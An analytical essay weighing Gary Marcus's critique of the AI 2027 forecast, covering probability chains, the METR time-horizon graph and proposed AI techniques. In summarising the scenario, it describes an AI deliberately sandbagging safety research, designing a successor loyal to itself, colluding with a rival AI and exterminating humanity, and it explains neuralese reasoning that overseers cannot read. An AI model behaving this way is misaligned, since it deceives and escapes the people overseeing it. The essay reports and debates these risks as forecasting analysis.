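# Gary Marcus's critique of the AI 2027 scenario

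## What AI 2027 says, and where Marcus stands

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses the best humans by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, put it online on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that within a decade superhuman AI will change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did, and the story is their best guess at how that might go. In May the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, a post on his Substack newsletter. He published a second post about it in November, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

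The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a rougher forecast of the same kind, "What 2026 Looks Like". Kokotajlo and colleagues have scored that forecast themselves. They say it correctly predicted chain-of-thought (models that write out their reasoning before they answer), spending more computing power on each answer, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million, but got many things wrong.

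Of his four co-authors, Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the think tank RAND, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The fourth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the drafts to make them readable. In August 2026, Lifland recounted the project's history on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, and guessed that Alexander's rewriting had a lot to do with its success. Marcus's complaint that the scenario reads like a thriller is mostly about that rewriting.

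### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Lifland talks about AI that could do basically all human work, while the company in the scenario announces AGI when it releases a model better than its own typical employee. Kokotajlo and colleagues define superintelligence as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

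An intelligence explosion is supposed to lead from one to the other. AI does the research that improves AI, the improved AI does that research faster, and the cycle repeats.

In *AI 2027* the loop begins in earnest with a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiments are worth running.

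### The story

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps for a user, such as ordering a burrito. They bungle many tasks, though specialised coding agents are already saving some people hours or days. By late 2025 OpenBrain, a stand-in for whichever American company leads the field, has trained Agent-1, which is good at many things and great at helping with AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help, so a week's work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. (AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.) OpenBrain then releases Agent-1 to the public. It is something like "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". By the end of 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

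In January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which never stops training and triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research. In February, China steals Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Agent-3, the superhuman coder, follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed.

All that coding labour only quadruples the pace of research, because experiments still need computing power and someone still has to choose the right ones. By June the AIs are getting better at choosing experiments too, and the multiplier has reached ten. Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is a better AI researcher than any human, 300,000 of them run at once, and OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

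Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its training has left it with goals its makers did not intend. The first evidence is a test in which adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, which suggests they had been doing it badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. In October, with China two months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits according to what they choose.

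In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and OpenBrain puts it to work in November 2027. Superintelligence follows in December. During 2028, Agent-5 becomes the American government's trusted adviser and manages a booming robot economy. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty in 2029 that secretly serves them both, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

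In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so that researchers can catch it plotting. An aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and answers to a small committee of executives and officials. People eventually settle the solar system. Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a happier ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not write one that seemed realistic.

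Kokotajlo and colleagues are more confident in some parts of this forecast than others. Through the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the forecast depends mainly on the feedback loop, and they thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

### The research behind the dates

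The AI Futures Project's *Research* page has five supplements to the scenario. They cover computing power, the date of the superhuman coder, the progress from there to superintelligence (the "takeoff"), the goals such systems might acquire, and how easily spies could steal the systems. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) complained that a lot of people had missed these supplements, which he said turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

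Two of the five supplements concern dates. Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. The first extends a trend that the research group METR had measured in AI systems' time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The second method estimates when AI will max out a set of research-engineering tests, then adds time for each remaining gap between those tests and real work, such as handling huge codebases or working without feedback. In the takeoff supplement, the forecasters estimate how long humans alone would need to reach each later milestone, then shorten that time based on how much the AI available at that point would speed them up.

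The year in AI 2027's title came from Kokotajlo's own expectations when the writing began in early 2024. Lifland told AXRP that the computing forecast and the work on AI goals came early and fed into the plot. The two supplements on dates came later. The takeoff work helped to space out the milestones, but otherwise those two mainly set out the team's reasoning, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. This doesn't make the year wrong, but the team used the models more to defend the date than to arrive at it, which weakens Alexander's point as it applies to the two supplements on which the title depends.

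### The likeliest year and the median year

Did the authors think all this would happen in 2027? They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. The likeliest year is called the mode. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and it can fall well after the mode. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs about when some milestone will arrive:

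| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 11% | 54% |
| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% | 84% |
| Later or never | 16% | 100% |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for the milestone, so 2027 is the mode. But the forecaster gives only a 28% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, and the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029, which is the median. The median is later than the mode because the milestone could arrive only a little sooner than expected but could arrive much later.

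The real forecasts were lopsided in this way. In April 2025, after allowing for everything their models left out, Lifland and Jurkovic gave medians for the superhuman coder of 2030 and 2028 respectively. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave a median of 2033. Lifland's 80% confidence interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. AI 2027 dates this milestone to March 2027, but Lifland, one of its main writers, thought there was about an even chance that it would still not have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo had the earliest median of the authors whose views Lifland described. It was about 2027 when the writing started and had moved later by publication.

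In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the top of the site saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. A month later, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full coding automation back by a further three to five years. Showing that superintelligence will probably not arrive in 2027 therefore does not contradict them, although they did put the year in the title.

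### Marcus

Marcus was sceptical of neural networks long before AI 2027. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that the networks of the day failed to generalise beyond the examples they had trained on. He has since made the same case against large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He argues that LLMs do well near their training data but fail unpredictably away from it, so no one can rely on them, and that making them bigger does not fix this. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a February 2025 column by him with "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" in the headline, and he made a similar case to the physicist Brian Greene in the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*.

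Agents have the same trouble, since companies build them on top of LLMs. In his critique of *AI 2027*, Marcus expected agents that help with research to stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. He also tracks his own forecasts. In 2018 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that Duplex, Google's system for making phone calls on a user's behalf, would work as well as advertised, and he counts that forecast as correct.

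Marcus agrees with more of AI 2027 than the word "fiction" suggests. He thinks the danger it describes is real, that society is not ready for superhuman AI, and that people could misuse such systems even if the systems never turned on anyone. He mostly supports its aim of scaring readers into action, and he too wants to slow the race between AI companies. He writes that the authors "have chops" and deserve a hearing. He accepts the scenario's description of stumbling agents in mid-2025 and finds "a decent argument" in its appendix that superhuman coding could arrive by 2027. He highly doubts that AGI will arrive within three years but "can't absolutely promise" that it won't within ten. The gap between his timeline and Lifland's medians is real but smaller than the rhetoric implies.

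Marcus says of AI 2027 that he read "a little piece of it in draft". In a June 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) remarked that some reviewers had seen only bits of the text. A commenter with the username Jonas V replied that Marcus had received the full draft, including background research, and that "only read bits of it" would be more accurate. Jonas V did not say how he knew, but his account is compatible with Marcus's, since Marcus could have received the full draft and read only a little of it.

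The finished version of AI 2027 was public when Marcus wrote his critique, and he quotes it at length, but he gets some of it wrong. He dates Agent-5 to 2028, but OpenBrain starts using it in November 2027. He says humanity falls in a "bloodless coup", but that coup happens in the slowdown ending and topples the Chinese government. He also says the authors never consider working with China. In fact, China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause in the race ending, and diplomats in the slowdown ending consider a joint "CERN for AI", which Marcus himself recommends. This last error undercuts one of his complaints. The other two are careless but don't undermine his main objections.

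Marcus objects that AI 2027 tells one story without giving odds for the alternatives, and that the probabilities of its many unlikely steps multiply to almost zero. He says it does not explain how anyone would build each Agent from the one before. In his view, it also ignores the AI field's long history of broken promises, relies on a flawed METR graph, asserts the comparison with the Industrial Revolution without arguing for it, and uses thriller techniques to cover these gaps. His most serious objection is that stories like this one make AGI look imminent, which helps AI companies raise money, encourages hawks in Washington and Beijing, and so speeds up the race that the authors want to slow.

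## Whether one detailed story can be a forecast

Marcus's case against treating *AI 2027* as a forecast rests on four premises:

1. The story needs many separate things to happen, most of them unlikely.
2. The chance that they all happen is the product of their separate chances, which is tiny.
3. The authors give no probabilities for the steps and no alternative scenarios, so readers can't see how tiny it is.
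4. Vivid detail makes readers overrate the chance anyway.

When discussing vivid detail, Marcus mentions the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. They described an invented woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and marched against nuclear power. They asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In one version, about 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Adding a detail to a description can never make it more probable, but a detail that fits makes it easier to believe.

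*AI 2027* is full of details that fit together, and its authors wanted them to make the story feel real. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument does. When Kokotajlo and Alexander presented the story on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the discussion was about going month by month to make the arrival of AGI "feel earned". So Marcus is right that the story persuades partly through its detail. Its likelihood is a separate question, and he needs numbers to answer it.

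### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus supposes that the scenario depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He calls 5% generous, "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous", and says he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid. He never lists the eight conditions, but the steps he mentions include reliable agents, a new way for AI to think and remember, particular political choices, machines with their own motives, and humans who don't resist.

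Where does the 5% come from? He gives reasons to doubt some of the steps, but none for one in 20 across the board, and the answer depends enormously on that figure:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000000004% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely would give the whole scenario about a one-in-six chance, which is high for one that ends in extinction.

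The bigger problem is assuming that the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research turns out to be easy to automate, in which case each step has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, each step has a 5% chance. Overall, each step has a 22% chance (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05). If eight such steps were independent, the chance of all eight happening would be about 0.0005%. But because they all depend on how easy AI research is to automate, the chance is about 8.6%, nearly 16,000 times as high. Almost all of that 8.6% comes from the case where automation is easy (0.2 × 0.9⁸).

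The gap is so large because each success is evidence about which world we are in. With these invented numbers, the chance of the next step rises from 22% to 75% after one success and to 89% after two.

Many of the technical steps in *AI 2027* are plausibly correlated. An AI that can write code reliably for days helps to build the AI that chooses experiments well, and the same facts about training would make both possible. The political steps look less connected, so correlation raises the probability of the technical forecast more than that of the whole story. A 6–4 committee vote, for example, could go either way however good the AI is.

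The statistician Nate Silver made the same kind of mistake as Marcus in August 2015, when he gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and allowed him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, uses this as its main example. It argues that a forecaster can make almost anything look impossible, including things that go on to happen, by listing enough stages and refusing to be very confident about any of them. It also warns that such calculations may sound especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake people make about Linda, whom Marcus brings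 up shortly before he multiplies his eight tickets.

Multiplication still gives the right answer if each factor is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, and long chains of events often are improbable. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the article quotes, wants people to abandon the method altogether, which seems too strong. Marcus could redo his calculation with conditional chances and might still get a small number. But to get one in 26 billion, he would have to be nearly certain in advance that success at one step barely changes the chance of success at the next.

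### What the sum is about

What exactly is supposed to have a one-in-26-billion chance? There are at least three candidates:

- Events unfold just as the story has them.
- AI reaches superintelligence by the story's dates.
- AI takes over AI research and then escapes human control, by some route, at some point.

Marcus mixes two objections. He writes that if one longshot is late, "the entire timeline is moved back", and a few sentences later that if any single step doesn't happen, "the entire scenario falls apart". A late step would make the dates wrong, while a missing step would make the exact story wrong. The broad claim could still be true in either case, unless every possible route to the predicted outcome requires the missing step.

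Marcus's calculation applies only to the exact story, because he requires all eight conditions to hold for the scenario to unfold "as advertised". It doesn't show whether superintelligence will arrive in 2029, or whether it could arrive without a Chinese theft or without car factories switching to robots (a conversion he thinks AI 2027 trivialises). In the same post, he expects the scenario to be too early "by years if not decades". That view is reasonable, and very different from thinking that an asteroid is more likely.

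AI 2027's authors don't think the exact story is likely either. Lifland told AXRP that any specific prediction of an AI's goals is unlikely to be right, and he recalled giving the goals in the story perhaps 10% or 20%. He also said that many of his co-authors put the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone close to 50%, while his own estimate is lower. Multiplying 10–20% by 50% gives the story's particular ending a 5–10% chance if misaligned AI has already taken over, before accounting for the story's dates or committee vote.

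In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast. People can dispute that estimate, and the AI field's record of missed dates gives Marcus a better argument against it than his lottery-ticket argument. He recalls people hearing in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. By May 2025, the cars had reached about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. That record is a good reason to move the scenario's dates back, but a much weaker reason to think the predicted events will never happen.

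### The missing odds and alternatives

The supplements to AI 2027 contain full probability distributions for when the superhuman coder might arrive, so Marcus's claim that the authors give no probabilities is not true as he states it. He discusses one of these distributions himself. He wanted a decision tree with a probability on every branch, and he guessed that the story had nothing like that behind it.

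Kokotajlo and colleagues' account of how they wrote AI 2027 supports Marcus's criticism. They wrote the first period, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and did it again. Lifland told AXRP that they never worked out in detail what they were optimising for. Roughly, they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, without making it too normal.

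Marcus also says that AI 2027 describes no other scenarios, then concedes in a footnote that it has two endings and that he is discussing the darker one. The slowdown ending is a real political alternative but hardly a technological one, because the story splits only after Agent-4 has surpassed every human AI researcher. Neither ending shows the future Marcus expects, in which AI gets stuck in 2026 and stays stuck, so he is mostly right about the lack of alternatives.

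The AI 2027 team calls its story "one of many possible futures" and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Lifland said the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped. Marcus sketched his own alternative in a June 2025 debate with Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025). His scenario took up about four minutes of the two-hour debate. It describes a shift to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

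### Too smooth

A writer called Yitzi took up the invitation. In his version, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power, and the intelligence explosion is delayed until the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues responded in spring 2025 in a general reply to critics that does not mention Marcus. They agreed this could happen and said such shocks are part of the reason their median year is later than their most likely one.

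They suppose that a crash, a Taiwan war and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each shock probably won't happen, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome leaves out all three. But if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The most likely single story can therefore have fewer shocks than the future probably will.

This calculation assumes independence, as Marcus's does, but a war over Taiwan would probably crash the markets too. If the three shocks always came together, the chance of at least one would be only 30%, and "more likely than not" would no longer follow. Still, the assumption affects this result much less than it affects Marcus's, and there are other things that could go wrong besides these three.

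Lifland made the same point to AXRP, using the example of a 3% chance each month that something "super crazy" happens. From April 2025 to the end of 2027, that comes to a 63% chance of at least one such event, even though in any given month the safe guess is that none happens. He thinks the scenario should probably have included more crazy events. But he said that any particular one would have been very unlikely and would have given critics more to attack.

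Max Harms made this complaint in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. Harms calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He blames the method of repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, which invites the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take because the plan has no room for trouble. He thinks surprises can slow AI down much more than they can speed it up. He predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and he wished AI 2027 had said so more prominently. He also asked Kokotajlo for statistics on the outcomes of the project's tabletop exercises, about 25 sessions in which participants acted out the arrival of advanced AI. Those figures would be the closest thing to the range of outcomes that Marcus wanted.

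Harms sees much the same weakness in AI 2027 as Marcus does but reaches a very different conclusion. He thinks the shocks would delay the scenario by a few years, and he still expects humans to lose control.

Some shocks may cause even less delay than that. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The authors accepted the figure but replied that the computing power behind the largest AI models grows about fourfold a year, so the tariffs might delay progress by only a few months. They acknowledged that a full recession could matter more.

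### Does the story speed up the race?

Marcus's most serious charge is that *AI 2027* speeds up the AI race, and it doesn't depend on any of this arithmetic. He calls the scenario "practically marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the plot centers on conflict between America and China, he also expects hawks in both countries to give those companies even more money and power. He adds that the scenario encourages short-term measures such as export controls at the expense of research into safer kinds of AI. He considers such measures futile because China will catch up anyway.

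Marcus's alternative is a "CERN for AI", which he first proposed in 2017 and named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Countries would pool their efforts on AI safety and ideally develop new, more transparent kinds of AI, since he thinks attempts to make today's opaque language models safe have achieved little.

AI 2027 says that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation", that its goal is accuracy, and that it hopes the scenario doesn't come true. This would answer an accusation of bad motives, but Marcus calls the cause noble and objects to the scenario's effect. The scenario can work as an advertisement even if it is meant as a sincere warning.

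The slowdown ending is a better answer, because in it people see the danger and stop, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that superintelligence is unstoppable. But a hawk could like that ending too, since America's AI turns out aligned and China's does not, and a reader in Washington might conclude that America should stay ahead. Harms doesn't find the ending believable. He sees "wildly optimistic miracles" in it and calls it an exercise in hope.

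Harms also responds to the worry that such stories are self-fulfilling. He agrees that nobody should assume the race is unavoidable, but he thinks forecasters should say what they believe, and the race ending seems far truer to him. He argues that countries will stop racing only once everyone knows it is a bad strategy, and that documents like *AI 2027* help spread that knowledge. This is a decent reply if the danger is close, but if AGI is decades away, as Marcus suspects, the warning comes far too early and the companies still get their publicity now.

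AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is the closest thing to a practical answer, and it is openly a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists a deal with China, monitoring of the world's main sources of computing power, and deterrence through the threat of destroying that computing power. Marcus wants governments to do research together, while this plan has them restrain each other. Both depend on cooperation with China, so it is hard to argue that the plan helps the hawks.

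There is little evidence of what effect *AI 2027* had. Almost a million people visited the site in its first few weeks, and the authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, but that only shows that it got attention. Its most important known reader is Vice President JD Vance. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in 2025 whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Marcus could point to the fear of China in that answer, and the authors could point out that Vance did not rule out a pause. But the answer doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind, and America had already been restricting chip sales to China since 2022.

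The scenario's effect on investment is no easier to trace. In their spring 2025 reply, the authors noted that investors already valued Safe Superintelligence, which had never made a product, at $30 billion, so they hardly needed a story to excite them. Lifland, who as a co-author is hardly a neutral judge, believes the scenario's overall effect was good, and guesses that people who come to AI safety through *AI 2027* have a clearer picture of the threat than those who come by other routes. Marcus names no investor or official who acted differently after reading it.

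## Whether the scenario explains how its AI systems would be built

*AI 2027* describes five Agents that arrive within about two years, each far better than the last. Marcus says the scenario gives "no actual means" of building them, and he compares the jumps in ability to dilithium crystals and warp drive from *Star Trek*.

Kokotajlo and colleagues answer in two ways. Their story names techniques that AI companies were already trying in 2025, and in the supplement on dates the forecasters extend measured trends without assuming that any particular technique will sustain them. A trend can outlast any one technique. Chipmakers, for example, kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades by changing methods whenever one reached its limits. So Marcus has to explain why the trends would stop, as well as show that the named techniques are doubtful.

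### Agents that help with research

In AI 2027, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. Marcus, writing in May 2025, seriously doubted that six months was long enough to fix the errors of existing agents, and he expected agents to remain demos for years.

He was roughly right about the date. In surveys, Anthropic's staff said AI sped up their coding by a factor of about 1.25 in autumn 2025 and four by April 2026. They may well overrate their company's product. METR measured a gain of only 4–20%, but the keenest users of AI were less willing to join its study. In summer 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled coding speed.

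But agents had moved beyond demos less than a year after Marcus wrote. Even if Anthropic's fourfold figure is inflated, its staff were by then describing tools they used in their own work.

Marcus also expected agents to inherit the "boneheaded errors" of the language models inside them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

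Small errors matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never notices its errors, will complete a 50-step task only 36% of the time. Marcus was right that the errors would persist, but they have limited agents much less than he expected, partly because agents can check their work and try again.

### Training data that machines make

Synthetic data is training material that a computer generates. It works best when a computer can check the answers. For example, a program can produce a million algebra problems with solutions, or run a model's code against tests. Marcus accepts that this has greatly improved AI at mathematics and coding. But nobody knows how to generate reliable examples of what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones, or of what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. He adds that driverless-car companies have used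 synthetic data for close to a decade without solving driving.

OpenBrain also gets data by paying people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and it trains Agent-2 on video games, coding challenges and research problems. Marcus quotes a passage about data centres producing synthetic data to show that Agent-2 "just happens, by magic", but the passage describes March 2027, when Agent-2 already exists. To start the intelligence explosion, the AI has to be good at AI research, where experiments often give a measurable result, and it doesn't need to understand tariffs first. Still, Lifland conceded in 2026 that the team's forecasting model does not treat data as a separate bottleneck, and that doing so would probably push his dates back a bit.

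Forecasting contests come closest to testing Marcus's examples. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

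The answers to these questions can be checked only after the events happen, so nobody can mass-produce the questions like algebra problems. The results show that AI can learn to judge messy world events, though not that synthetic data made the difference, and Marcus gave readers little reason to expect that so soon. His doubt is more justified for questions that nobody knows how to score, such as what a drone war would do to the region over 20 years.

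### Learning every day and thinking without words

A language model normally stops learning when its developer finishes training it. It can use what a customer tells it during a conversation, but its weights stay the same. Continual learning would let a model keep learning from what it encounters, as a new employee does. This is difficult because a neural network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it had learned before.

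Marcus says Agent-2 requires a full solution to this old problem. AI 2027 describes a system that is much easier to build, in which OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day on data that the previous day's version produced. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain how OpenBrain keeps the daily updates from damaging old skills.

Agent-3 depends on two more techniques. Marcus writes "whatever that is" about one of them, neuralese recurrence, but the AI 2027 site has a box explaining it. A model that reasons in text has to put each step of its thinking into words before it can build on it. A word or word-piece picked from about 100,000 options carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. That is roughly the size of a single number inside the model, whereas the internal signal behind each word consists of thousands of numbers. With neuralese, the model feeds the whole signal back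 into itself. Each step of its thinking could then carry much more information, but people could no longer read its reasoning.

The other technique is iterated distillation and amplification. Developers first give a model more time than usual to work on a problem, or run many copies of it together. Then they train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with that model. DeepMind's Go-playing programs improved in a similar way, by searching through possible moves and then learning to pick good ones with less searching.

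So Marcus is wrong to call these techniques "mumbo jumbo". Researchers at Meta had already published a small-scale version of neuralese in 2024. But Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged that, as far as they knew, no leading company used it in its best models, probably because it makes training less efficient. They guessed that the trade-off would change by 2027, and that some other method might do the same job if it didn't, but they had little evidence for this. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are due in January and March 2027, so neither deadline has passed.

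### Drives

The plot also depends on AI systems that pursue their own goals. Marcus calls this "pure storytelling". He says that models have long written text in response to instructions, but that none has developed drives in any deep sense.

AI 2027 does describe how training could give a model "drives". Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and a model that first makes sure it understands the task completes more of them, so training strengthens its tendency to seek clarity. The same process could strengthen a tendency to make its results look good. Kokotajlo and colleagues put "drives" in quotation marks and tell readers who dislike such language to substitute "behaves as if". The plot depends only on the behaviour, because an AI that acts as if it wants power is as dangerous as one that really does.

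A habit of making results look good is still far from a plan to take over. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described the story's AIs as moving from one to the other gradually, first doing things that don't fit human goals and later actively pursuing different goals.

The mechanism explains the first stage much better than the second. Marcus is wrong that this part is only storytelling, but he has good reason to treat a takeover as possible and far from certain.

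### The METR graph

To measure a model's time horizon, METR gives it software tasks and records, or sometimes estimates, how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about twice as fast in 2024–25.

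Marcus calls the graph "flawed but popular" and says AI 2027 assumes that every exponential will continue forever. As a counterexample, he notes that extrapolating a newborn's early growth for long enough gives a trillion-pound baby. The measurements also have problems. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic tests, unlike much real work, and the people it timed were often new to the task. Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland for AXRP, pointed out that the human times come only from people who succeeded, so a job counts as a one-hour job even if only one person in 10,000 can do it in that time.

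Lifland agreed that the benchmark has many flaws but still found it the most useful thing to extrapolate. Filan put the latest 50% time horizon at about 14 hours, and Lifland thought it had probably been about two hours a year earlier. Those rough figures imply that the time horizon doubled about every four months, which is faster than its long-run average. However, METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure it for much longer.

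### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecasters went further than Marcus's complaint suggests. Lifland assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth, 10% to slower growth, and 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

On this faster curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months.

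The forecasters started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of work, and Lifland thought ten years. With their central values and a 2,000-hour working year, the two curves give these results:

| Time horizon needed | Doublings | Plain exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
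| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Only Jurkovic's target with the faster curve gives a date in 2027. These figures leave out two adjustments that the forecasters made to both curves: the months needed to make the coder cheap and the speedup from AI's help with research.

The physicist titotal criticized the faster curve in the June 2025 critique. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting point, so the initial measurement hardly matters. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though its median moved later, to 2035. titotal also fitted two curves about equally well to METR's 11 data points, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

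The boost from AI-assisted research had a similar problem. titotal ran that part of the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools were adding only 3–30%. A graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.

In response, Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph did not represent the model's typical path, dropped one argument for the faster curve, and accepted that so many hand-picked numbers were a reason to distrust the forecast. He also replied that, given the rest of the model, even someone very confident that the trend has no built-in acceleration should put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

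He still thinks the trend will bend upwards, and by the AXRP interview he put the chance at about 90%. An AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve has to reach infinity eventually. He also thinks going from a hundred-year task to a 500-year one takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because an AI that can do a hundred-year task can already plan and correct its mistakes.

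That is a reasonable argument that the curve will eventually bend, but the 2027 forecast depends on when, which the argument doesn't establish. Lifland said the method's two biggest limitations are that the curve's shape is difficult to set and that people disagree widely about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project began giving more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is easier to estimate how large that speed-up should be when coding is fully automated. Marcus was right to distrust forecasts built on the graph, even though the trend has held up.

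### Benchmarks and gaps

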